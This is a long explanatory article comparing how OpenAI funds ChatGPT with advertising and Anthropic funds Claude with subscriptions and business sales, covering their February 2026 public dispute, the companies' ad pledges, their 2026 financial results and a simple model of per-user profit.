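# Ads or subscriptions: how OpenAI and Anthropic fund their chatbots, and the dispute of February 2026

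## The February 2026 dispute and what each company promised

ChatGPT and Claude are AI chatbots. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) writes a reply, such as a recipe, an essay plan or working software. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, and Anthropic makes Claude. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI leaders quit to form Anthropic in 2021, according to WTOP's *Anthropic, OpenAI rivalry spills into new Super Bowl ads* (2026), and the two San Francisco companies have been rivals ever since.

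Every reply uses computing power, so a chatbot costs more to run as people use it more. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and in early 2026 OpenAI turned to advertising to cover part of the cost. Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no ads and that the company would continue to rely on revenue from subscriptions and business customers. The two companies then argued about it in public, partly through television commercials during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The dispute raises the question of whether a company that sells ads will end up building a different assistant from one that sells subscriptions, and whether users would be able to tell.

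### What each company sold

By February 2026, an individual in the United States could choose among four ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists their prices. Ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, the ad-supported tiers. Anthropic's undated help page *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Claude's prices for individuals. Its *Updates to Claude Team* (2026), which announced a price cut on 28 January, gives the prices for small teams.

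| Plan | US price per month | Ads from 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Yes, with an opt-out |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | No |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 | No |
| Claude Free | $0 | No |
| Claude Pro | $20, or $200 a year | No |
| Claude Max | $100 or $200, by amount of use | No |
| Claude Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual discount | No |
| Claude Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual discount | No |

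Both companies also sold larger contracts to organisations, and OpenAI kept ads out of its Business, Enterprise and Education plans.

Go is the only plan in the list whose subscribers pay and still see ads. OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025 and extended it to 170 more countries before bringing it to the US. For $8 a month, subscribers got ten times the messages, file uploads and images of the free plan, plus a longer memory. The more capable reasoning models required Plus or a higher plan. Anthropic had no plan at Go's price, so the next step up from free Claude for an individual was $20 a month.

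### From "last resort" to the first ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken against advertising less than two years earlier. At Harvard University in May 2024 the idea of an ad-supported ChatGPT came up, and Altman replied, in the words SmarterX printed, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." Altman also called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and gave a reason: ads pull a company's incentives away from those of its users. (Some later accounts, among them Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026), put the talk in October 2024, but Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024) reported the visit in May.)

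Calling ads a last resort did not rule them out, and Altman's tone later softened. In a later interview that Search Engine Land quoted, he said he thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would leave users better off, though he did not yet know what it was.

The decision became public on 16 January 2026, when Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced it in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Go was coming to the US, and OpenAI would start testing ads there on Free and Go within weeks. Simo also set out five principles for the ads and showed mock-ups of them.

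Anthropic answered on 4 February with a written pledge titled *Claude is a space to think* and a set of comic commercials about chatbots that try to sell things. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* treated the two as one launch, with the pledge as the serious part and the Super Bowl commercial as the pitch to consumers.

Altman replied the same day in a post on X, which Tom's Guide's *So clearly dishonest* (2026) reprinted in full. He said that he had laughed at the commercials but that they were dishonest, because OpenAI's most important ad principle forbids exactly what they depict. "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," he wrote. He also described Anthropic as a company that sells an expensive product to rich people, blocks companies it dislikes, including OpenAI, from using its coding tool, and now wants to dictate other companies'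 business models.

The companies' prices support only part of this. Claude had a free version, and its $20 and $200 plans cost the same as ChatGPT's. But OpenAI also had an $8 plan, which Anthropic lacked, and far more free users. Altman said that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the whole US use Claude. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, made a bigger claim, that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has users in the world. Altman's post gave no figures to support the comparison. Asked about the line in Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s CMO on the brand’s Super Bowl spot, the AI Bowl* (2026), Rouch said it was meant to help people picture the difference between the two business models.

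In the same interview, Rouch called the response "a moment of passion". Rouch praised the commercials as funny and well made, but objected that they showed a frightening version of chatbot ads after OpenAI had said its ads would be clearly labeled and would never influence answers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Anthropic was really committing never to sell its users' attention or data to advertisers. WTOP reported that Amodei, who seldom posts on X, did not respond.

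On 8 February, Anthropic aired two Super Bowl commercials, a 60-second one shortly before kick-off and a 30-second one during the game. OpenAI ran its own, about people building things with its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) reported that false stories had spread on X that OpenAI had changed its commercial at the last minute. Anthropic did change its own. Its clips had originally ended with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (The Verge, 2026) reported that the broadcast version ended with the message that ads have their "time and place", and that conversations with AI aren't it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, denied on breakfast television that the campaign was about OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the original closing line, given what OpenAI had announced less than three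 weeks before.

The next day, 9 February, OpenAI turned on ads for logged-in adults in the US on its Free and Go plans, and explained how in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

### What the commercials depict and what OpenAI had announced

The agency Mother made four films for the campaign. *Anthropic jabs at OpenAI with Super Bowl ad*, from heise online, describes the joke they share. One person wants help from another, who plays the chatbot, pausing briefly before each reply and then answering in perfectly formed sentences. In the middle of the advice, the chatbot character brings up a product, which baffles the first person.

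In the 60-second film, a man asks a therapist how to communicate better with his mother. The therapist offers bland suggestions, then recommends a dating site that matches young men with older women. In the 30-second film, a man doing pull-ups asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer collects personal details as if to draw up a plan, then offers a discount code and recommends insoles so that "short kings can stand tall", according to Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad*. The other two films are about a business idea and an essay.

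Mother, the agency behind the campaign, told the Clio Awards, an advertising prize, that it had asked an unnamed competitor's model ordinary questions and borrowed the wording and structure of its responses. The campaign's sales pitches could not have come from ChatGPT's ads, because none were running yet.

The dispute depends on the difference between two kinds of advertising. A *separate ad* is labelled, appears apart from the answer and doesn't change the answer's text. A *sponsored answer* is one in which a payment has shaped the wording or recommendation. The therapist and the trainer give sponsored answers without labelling them, but OpenAI had announced separate ads. In its main mock-up, a user asks for Mexican dinner-party recipes, and a grocer's ad for hot sauce appears below the recipes in a separate box marked as sponsored.

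The commercials therefore differ from the announced format in who delivers the pitch, where it appears and whether it is labeled. They probably differ in subject too, because OpenAI had said that during the test ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. That rule might exclude the sessions with the therapist and the trainer, depending on whether OpenAI's systems classify a question about a user's mother as mental health and one about stomach muscles as health.

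The insoles and the hot sauce both appear because somebody talks about something they want. OpenAI's January post likewise described ads chosen "based on your current conversation". By 9 February, the description also included past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Anyone who found the commercials creepy because the chatbot used the conversation to sell things was reacting to something OpenAI's system does, though it puts the ad in a box.

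One of OpenAI's mock-ups comes closer to what Anthropic's films depict. It shows a user planning a trip to Santa Fe, a sponsored listing for some desert cottages, and then a chat window in which the user can ask about them. It differs from the films because the listing is labelled and the user has to open the chat, but the ad now starts a conversation instead of just sitting in a box beneath an independent answer. The January post does not explain who would control the replies. OpenAI partly answered this on a later help page, which says that ChatGPT can't see the ads on a user's screen by default, that a user can choose to share an ad and ask about it, and that advertisers have no influence over what ChatGPT then writes.

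Altman's complaint is fair about the announced ad format. But the films can also be read as a forecast of where chatbot advertising leads, which no one could confirm or refute in February 2026. Anthropic made that forecast openly in its written pledge.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI named each principle and described it in one or more sentences. The principles vary considerably in how much they commit the company to and in whether outsiders could detect a breach.

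The *mission alignment* pledge commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI promised that its pursuit of advertising would always support its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and would make AI more accessible. It is difficult to think of an ad that would break this pledge, and no outsider could test whether OpenAI was keeping it. Ads on the $20 plan, or more ads on the free plan, would bring in money to serve free users.

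Altman and Rouch both relied on the promise of *answer independence*, which has more than one part. The easiest part to check is that ads are "always separate and clearly labeled", because anyone with a free account can look, and a single screenshot of an unlabelled ad would disprove it.

OpenAI's central promise, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," is much harder to police. Under it, OpenAI can't let an advertiser buy a mention in an answer or let a bid change which brand ChatGPT recommends. An outsider could test for this by asking the same shopping questions on free accounts with ads and free accounts that have opted out, then counting how often ChatGPT recommends the advertisers' products to each group. Each question would have to be asked many times because a model's replies vary. A consistent gap between the groups would be strong evidence of a breach.

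Finding no gap would prove less, because some kinds of influence would affect both sets of accounts equally. Suppose OpenAI trained its models towards replies that invite a follow-up question, or that drift towards things people buy, because such conversations earn more. No advertiser would have paid for any particular answer, and comparing accounts that share a model would not reveal the effect. Whether this counts as ads "influencing" answers depends on how broadly one reads the word. OpenAI also said it optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you", which suggests the broad reading, but it didn't define "helpful", and only its own training records could show what it optimizes for. ChatGPT can't by default see the ad next to its answer, which prevents the ad from shaping that answer directly but doesn't rule out influence through training.

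Under *conversation privacy*, OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. It therefore can't give advertisers transcripts or a list of people who have asked about mortgages. It can still use the conversations itself, which it must do to pick the ads. According to OpenAI's post of 9 February, advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as numbers of views and clicks. An advertiser can check what arrives in its own reports. It can also infer something from a click, because someone who arrives from an ad matched to recipes was quite likely asking about recipes. Users can't inspect what leaves OpenAI's servers, so they must trust the promise or wait for a regulator or a leak to reveal more.

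The principle of *choice and control* is the easiest to verify because it is mostly a list of settings. Users can turn off personalization and clear the data that OpenAI uses for ads. More importantly, OpenAI promises to "always offer a way to not see ads", including through a paid tier without them. Putting ads on every ChatGPT plan would break this promise, but a single ad-free plan at any price would satisfy it. OpenAI also says that Plus, Pro and the business plans will not include ads, but it made that statement outside the principles and without the word "always".

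The February post says free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, and OpenAI's help page adds that the ad-free option also lacks tools such as image creation. The post mentions no such option for Go subscribers. To avoid ads, they could pay $12 more a month for Plus, or return to the free plan and opt out there.

The last principle, *long-term value*, bears most directly on engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. It opens with "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", then places user trust and experience above revenue. The wording is narrow. It is in the present tense, while other principles use "always" and "never", and time spent is only one measure of engagement. A company could avoid optimizing for time spent and still set its teams targets for daily users, return visits or messages sent. Since OpenAI planned to put ads under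 answers, more messages would mean more places for an ad. It's also unclear whether "optimize" covers the training of the model, the goals of the product teams or both.

Outsiders could check almost none of these promises. Rising use would not prove that OpenAI was trying to increase it, because people also come back to products that help them. To find out, outsiders would need to see the company's internal targets and its rules for choosing which version of a feature to keep after a trial. They could tell whether OpenAI puts trust above revenue only if the two conflicted and they learned what the company gave up.

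OpenAI's January sentence on time spent is the promise that most directly addresses Anthropic's worry about engagement, but OpenAI didn't repeat it on 9 February, the day the ads began. OpenAI went through the same five headings that day, and under "Long-term value" it wrote about how ads can help people discover products. Its closing statement of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not time spent. OpenAI did write that the test put the January principles into practice, so it hadn't withdrawn anything.

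The protections for minors and sensitive topics are weaker commitments still, because they are conditions of a trial. OpenAI introduced both with the words "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Outsiders can probe them by asking ChatGPT about an illness and checking whether an ad appears below the answer.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised that "Claude will remain ad-free." It said users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and those responses won't contain product placements that users "did not ask for".

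The first of Anthropic's commitments forbids the separate ads that OpenAI chose, and anyone can check it by using Claude. Its ban on advertiser influence makes the same promise as OpenAI's answer independence and is just as hard to verify from outside. However, Anthropic has no advertising business, so it has no advertisers' bids to keep away from its model.

Anthropic's pledge leaves more open than its commercials suggest. The qualification about what users ask for leaves room for shopping, and Anthropic wrote that it looked forward to "agentic commerce", in which Claude carries out a purchase or booking from start to finish. The company requires that the user, never an advertiser, initiate any dealing with a third party. That is a real constraint, but the pledge doesn't address whether Anthropic might take a commission from the seller. A commission on hotel bookings would give Anthropic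 a reason to prefer one hotel to another, even though no ad appeared on the screen. The post also doesn't cover chatbots that other businesses build on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic also claimed that when someone asks about running shoes or mortgage rates, Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and the claim is stronger than the business model supports. A subscription company wants free users to upgrade and subscribers to renew, and it saves money when answers cost less to produce. Any of these incentives could shape an assistant. Anthropic made the claim in the present tense, using the word "today", and added that it would "like to preserve" the situation.

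Anthropic argued that ads would create an incentive to maximise how much time people spend with Claude and how often they return, and that such measures can diverge from being helpful. It did not promise to refrain from maximising them, and made no explicit statement about its own practice on time spent, although OpenAI, which sells ads, did.

Anthropic wrote that it wants to expand access "without selling our users' attention or data to advertisers". Brockman singled out that phrase, with some reason, since wanting to expand access without selling data is weaker than promising never to sell it. The post's ban on ads covers most of the concern about selling attention, but its position on selling data depends on this sentence.

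Anthropic also said that if it needed to revisit its approach, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". The company could therefore reverse its policy, but not without explaining why. It set no notice period and named no circumstances that would justify the change. Outsiders could check compliance only afterwards, by seeing whether an explanation came with the ads. The clips, as Anthropic first released them, closed with the line "But not to Claude", which made no exception for a change of policy.

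OpenAI's lasting commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping at least one ad-free plan, while Anthropic made a much broader commitment but kept the right to withdraw it. Neither company named an outside auditor or offered users a remedy if it broke its promises.

### The argument from access and the argument from incentives

Altman's case starts with the "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". Altman wrote on X that access to AI "creates agency", meaning that someone with a capable assistant can learn, write, plan and build things that were out of reach before. If the good version costs $20 a month, those gains go to people who already have money, and the technology widens gaps it could have narrowed. But every message from people who can't pay costs money to answer, so someone else has to pay for it.

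On this view, a free assistant without ads would usually have tighter limits or a weaker model, and many people would have no assistant at all. In its January post, OpenAI promised that ads would fund "fewer usage limits". Rouch pointed to the history of the internet, where free services reached everyone because advertisers paid, and said that access to these tools shouldn't depend on ability to pay. People who hate ads can pay or accept fewer messages. If the ads stay in their box, free users get the same advice as before with a hot sauce ad underneath, which seems a small drawback for the poorest users and doesn't affect subscribers.

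Anthropic had a partial reply, though this was not its main argument. It pointed to its free version, AI training for educators in more than 60 countries and discounts for nonprofits, and said it might consider cheaper plans and regional pricing. But it called its decision "a choice with tradeoffs" and acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

That argument begins with what people tell a chatbot. Anthropic reported from an anonymised analysis of its own traffic that an "appreciable portion" of conversations (it gave no number) concern sensitive or deeply personal matters, the kind people might take to a trusted adviser. Suppose a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no ads to sell would explore stress, habits and surroundings, guided by whatever seems most useful. An ad-supported assistant would also consider whether this is a chance for a sale.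 Often both considerations lead to the same reply. When they don't, the user can't see the difference, because a recommendation written in prose isn't divided into paid and unpaid entries the way a page of search results is.

So far this is an argument against sponsored answers, and OpenAI could agree with all of it. Anthropic also objected to ads kept separate from the answers. These ads still earn more when people stay longer and come back more often, even though the most useful exchange may be a short one that settles the matter. That gives the company selling the ads a reason to encourage more use than people need.

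Anthropic conceded that some ad designs are better than others, and that transparent or opt-in ads "might avoid some of the concerns". But it argued that advertising incentives tend to expand over time as they become part of revenue targets and product plans, blurring boundaries that were once clear. It appealed to the history of ad-supported products without naming a case. It also worried that giving an AI model an advertising goal might have unintended effects, because developers still don't understand well how the goals they set a model turn into specific behaviour.

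This argument is strong because it doesn't require bad faith. OpenAI could sincerely believe in its five principles and keep them all at first, yet years of reasonable decisions, each made with a revenue target in mind, could still produce an assistant that serves its users a little less well. Altman had made the central point at Harvard in 2024, when he said that ads "fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with those of the company serving them.

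The two arguments are compatible. Ads could give a better assistant to people who would otherwise have a worse one, and could also slowly change what the assistant is like. Choosing between the two approaches would require some idea of how much free use the ads pay for and how strongly the incentive to sell ads affects the assistant.

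## What the companies' accounts show about who pays

Ads brought OpenAI only a few percent of its revenue in 2026. By the autumn, businesses supplied more than half of its revenue, and the company's losses, which investors have to cover, were larger than its revenue. Anthropic had no ad revenue and also got most of its money from businesses.

The best figures behind these statements come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November. It added results for July to September a week after filing. The SEC doesn't vouch for any of these figures. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly figures that follow them, so Anthropic's revenue for 2025 is audited, while its figures for 2026 would normally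 not be.

OpenAI has put off any share listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and has published no comparable accounts. The press got its revenue and loss figures from investor documents and unnamed people (marked "leaked" below). OpenAI announced its user numbers and ad revenue itself (marked "company-stated").

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
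|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | About $6.7 billion (calculated from leaked figures) | $11.6 billion (filed) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (leaked) | $17.0 billion (filed) |
| Operating result, April to June | $10.1 billion loss before stock pay (leaked) | $974 million profit (filed) |
| Operating result, July to September | $13.5 billion loss, or $10.9 billion before stock pay (leaked) | $567 million loss (filed) |
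| Share of revenue from businesses | More than half, autumn 2026 (company-stated) | Roughly 80%, before the filing (outside estimate) |
| Ad revenue | $3 billion run rate, early December 2026 (company-stated) | None (filed) |
| Share of US internet users, 2026 | 36.6% (outside forecast) | 5.4% (outside forecast) |

OpenAI's leaked losses deserve caution, judging by one press report about Anthropic that was less accurate on profitability than on revenue. Before Anthropic's amended filing came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed Bloomberg's figures for its third quarter, which were revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats these figures as settled. The filed revenue was $16.956 billion and the margin 15%, according to the research firm Sacra. Bloomberg's revenue figure was within 1% of the filed one, but its margin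 was four percentage points too low.

### Anthropic's customers and losses

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some customers pay according to how much they use its models, and others pay for a subscription. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reviewed the prospectus for readers in the advertising industry and found no ad business and no sign that Anthropic intends to start one. This finding is not a new promise from Anthropic, whose February pledge still stands and can still be revisited by the company.

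Usage fees and subscriptions don't correspond neatly to businesses and consumers, because a company can buy either. There are only outside estimates of how much Anthropic earns from each group. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put businesses at roughly 80% of revenue and counted more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year as of April. The investor site inter.capital ranks the API, which developers use to build on Claude and pay for by use, as the largest source of revenue. If businesses still accounted for 80% in the third quarter, everyone else paid Anthropic about $3.4 billion in those three months, more than ChatGPT ads would bring in over a full year at the latest run rate.

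Anthropic's prospectus reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but the loss has little to do with the cost of running Claude. About $72.4 billion of it is a change in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts, which investors can exchange for shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and under accounting rules Anthropic must record that rise as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

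The operating result is a better guide to whether customers cover costs, and it has moved between loss and profit. Anthropic lost roughly $1.7 billion in the first quarter and made $974 million in the second. It then lost $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion.

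This puts Anthropic under less immediate pressure than OpenAI to find new revenue, though the pressure may grow. The amended filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. If business customers stop increasing their spending, those commitments would give Anthropic a reason to reconsider ads. Whether it keeps its pledge depends heavily on what a small group of people wants. New shareholders could not force a change by themselves, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors.

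### OpenAI's customers and losses

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported this, citing a person familiar with the figures. OpenAI's losses also grew. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.50 per dollar of revenue.

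OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, while Anthropic's $567 million loss includes such pay. Including it brings OpenAI's loss to $13.5 billion, the figure Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. On that basis, OpenAI lost more than 20 times as much as Anthropic in the quarter, on about three-fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

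Early in November Brockman said OpenAI's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. If enterprise sales include developers' usage fees, consumers and advertisers together paid less than $5 billion in the quarter. Nearly all of that must have come from subscriptions, because ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter.

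At the start of December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so about one user in twelve pays. Subscriptions have risen by around 70% since February, if the 9 million paying business users OpenAI claimed then, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, are added to the 50 million subscribers it reported. Headlines called the rise a doubling because they compared the new total with the 50 million alone. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the 50 million covered only consumer plans, while the new total includes business plans. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are on Go, where subscribers may see ads.

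OpenAI's annualized revenue needs more care than its quarterly figures because it can change by billions of dollars depending on how it is calculated. In October the company told investors it was about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than the number in circulation a month earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that the higher number had come from OpenAI itself. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes it to media reports and explains the gap as a difference in method rather than a collapse in sales. OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on recent data.

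By the end of November OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to one of the Journal's sources. OpenAI's spokesman responded by pointing to new business, starting with advertising, which he said was "scaling rapidly".

### Ad revenue from $100 million to $3 billion

In the spring, ChatGPT's ads had a run rate of about $100 million. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August, less than 200 days after launch, that the run rate had reached $1 billion. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said at an industry event in early December that it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

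The last figure, $3 billion, is the least reliable because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, and a run rate treats a busy period as though it lasted all year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) makes this point and leaves open whether the pace will hold. The $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to ordinary weeks, and it is still a twentyfold rise since spring.

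A run rate is also a poor measure of what ads earned over the year. If ad revenue climbed steadily between the announced figures and stayed at the $3 billion pace through December, ads would have earned roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. That is less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for the year. At the December pace, ads would make up about 6% of annualized revenue, assuming the ad and total revenue rates are comparable.

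New Street Research, an investment research firm, expects far more. In July it projected that OpenAI's ad revenue would pass $100 billion in less than four years. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) called the forecast remarkably bullish. Ad revenue would have to grow about 33-fold from $3 billion, or almost triple every year. OpenAI needs money on a similar scale. Blake, citing the Financial Times, reports internal projections in which the company spends about $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 through 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. Those projections presumably already include some growth in ads.

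### What one user is worth

When OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, it also said that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Ads therefore bring in at most $1 a year per weekly user. An American on the Go plan pays $96 a year and may see ads too. Just over 10 million subscribers at that price, about 1% of the audience, would bring in as much as all the ads did in August. On the Plus plan, which costs $240 a year, it would take a little over 4 million.

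But the $1 average understates the revenue from each user who can see ads, because a large part of the audience can't. Some users are on ad-free plans or have opted out, and others live in the many countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. At the end of August it was selling them in just over 40 countries, some of which it had only recently added. If a quarter of weekly users could see ads (an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published the number), each of them would bring in about $4 a year. More people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week, so dividing the revenue among all of them would lower the average, though this effect is smaller.

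A chatbot can earn $1 billion a year from advertising with few ads and clicks per user. OpenAI says that most campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. If every advertiser paid for clicks, at an assumed $4 each, $1 billion would take 250 million clicks a year, or one click per weekly user every four years. If users clicked on one in every hundred ads shown, OpenAI would have to show 25 billion ads a year, or about two per user a month.

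To earn $100 billion a year at the same assumed prices and click rate, OpenAI would have to show each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users nearly six ads a day, counting people who can't currently see any. The average user would bring in about $83 a year, not far below the price of Go in the US. OpenAI could reach that total with fewer ads if it attracted more users, charged advertisers more or got people to click more often. Still, something about the product would have to change a lot. Anthropic's worry about ad targets is strongest here, though OpenAI's ad business in 2026 was too small to test it.

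### How much free use the ads can fund

Altman argued that ads let OpenAI serve people who can't pay. Checking this properly would require knowing what a typical free user costs OpenAI in computing power, but none of the leaked accounts separate that cost from research, staff or service to paying customers. The table instead shows how much of the cost of serving free users ads would cover under different assumptions. About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay.

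| Assumed serving cost per free user | Total per year | Covered by ads at $1 billion | Covered by ads at $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 a month | $1.3 billion | 76% | All of it |
| $0.25 a month | $3.3 billion | 30% | 91% |
| $0.50 a month | $6.6 billion | 15% | 45% |
| $1.00 a month | $13.2 billion | 8% | 23% |

At the December run rate, ads would pay for the whole free service only if the average free user cost OpenAI less than about 23 cents a month. For someone who sends 100 messages a month, that is less than a quarter of a cent per message. This is plausible for short text answers from a small model, but seems hard for long conversations, images or the more capable models.

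Ads cover very little of OpenAI's spending. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of nearly $21 billion. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year covered a little over 1% of that quarter's costs, and $3 billion a year would cover under 4%. For now, investors and paying customers are keeping ChatGPT free.

The access argument is stronger if ads only have to pay for some extra use, rather than the whole service. If an additional free message earns more from ads than it costs to answer, OpenAI can afford to raise the free limit, and users with no money get more help. Free users who opt out of ads get a smaller allowance, which is consistent with this explanation but also with OpenAI making the ad-free option worse so that few people choose it. OpenAI hasn't published what the free limits would have been without ads, which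 one would need to know to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI has reasons besides ads to keep a free plan. Free users may later subscribe, and people who like ChatGPT at home may want it at work. OpenAI ran the free service for more than three years before it showed the first ad. So it is too strong to say that free access depends on ads in 2026, but ads plausibly help pay for more of it, and the case for this will be stronger if the holiday run rate lasts.

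### Whether Anthropic can afford to do without ads

Claude's free plan has usage limits but no ads, and Anthropic serves far fewer people than OpenAI. The market research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

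That difference makes an ad-free policy much cheaper for Anthropic. Suppose the US ratio, about one to seven, held for free users worldwide, and each user cost 25 cents a month. Anthropic would then spend about $0.5 billion a year on its free users, less than 1% of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. OpenAI would spend $3.3 billion, about 8% of its revenue. The ratio and the cost are both guesses, but the gap between the companies is wide enough that it would remain even if both guesses were quite wrong.

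With an audience like ChatGPT's, Anthropic would have had 1.1 billion free users, and serving them at the same assumed cost would have taken about $825 million a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its promise, that would have been 17% of its revenue and would have added to an operating loss of $1.7 billion. By the third quarter it would have been about 5% of revenue. Anthropic could probably have found the money to keep its promise by then, although this would have used up most of the profit from its one good quarter. Finding the computing power might have been harder, because the company was already paying $5 billion for short-term capacity.

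So Altman and Rouch were right that the two companies face different problems, and refusing ads cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI. This doesn't make Anthropic's policy insincere. The company chose to build its business around companies and developers, and one benefit is that it has fewer free users to support.

### "An expensive product to rich people"

Altman's jibe about Anthropic's customers is partly right about prices but mostly wrong about who pays, because Claude's paying customers are mainly businesses. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, and that employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each Enterprise user who doesn't write code. That is more than an individual pays for Plus or Claude Pro, but most people wouldn't think of an employer buying software for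 its staff as a rich person. By November OpenAI was also earning most of its revenue from businesses, so Altman's description now fits his own company nearly as well.

Both companies offer individuals a free plan and a $20 monthly plan, so the accusation has some substance only for people who could afford $8 a month for OpenAI's Go plan but not $20. Even with the discount for paying a year in advance, Anthropic's cheapest paid plan costs $104 a year more than Go in the United States.

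## What economic theory says each way of charging rewards

Anthropic's argument about incentives depends on what a company gains or loses when somebody asks one more question. The companies' accounts show who pays them and how much, but not this gain or loss, which differs between ads, subscriptions and pay-per-use.

### The profit from one user

Let *n* stand for the number of answers a user gets in a month and *c* for the serving cost of an average answer. Ads need three more symbols: *a* is the average number of ads per answer, *k* is the share of those ads that the user clicks, and *p* is the price an advertiser pays per click. In a month, the company earns:

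Profit from ads = *n* × *a* × *k* × *p* − *n* × *c*

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, *F*, however much they use the service. If they stay for *m* months, the company earns over that time:

Profit from a subscription = *m* × (*F* − *n* × *c*)

With pay-per-use, the bill grows with the amount of work. Companies measure the work in tokens, which are short chunks of text. Let *w* be the number of tokens an average answer takes, *r* the price of a token and *s* its serving cost. The monthly profit is:

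Profit from pay-per-use = *n* × *w* × (*r* − *s*)

These formulas leave out salaries and the cost of training new models, because one more answer doesn't change either. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Within any one month, the most profitable subscriber is someone who pays and hardly uses the service. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company 2 cents, the company keeps $16 at 200 answers, $4 at 800, and nothing at 1,000.

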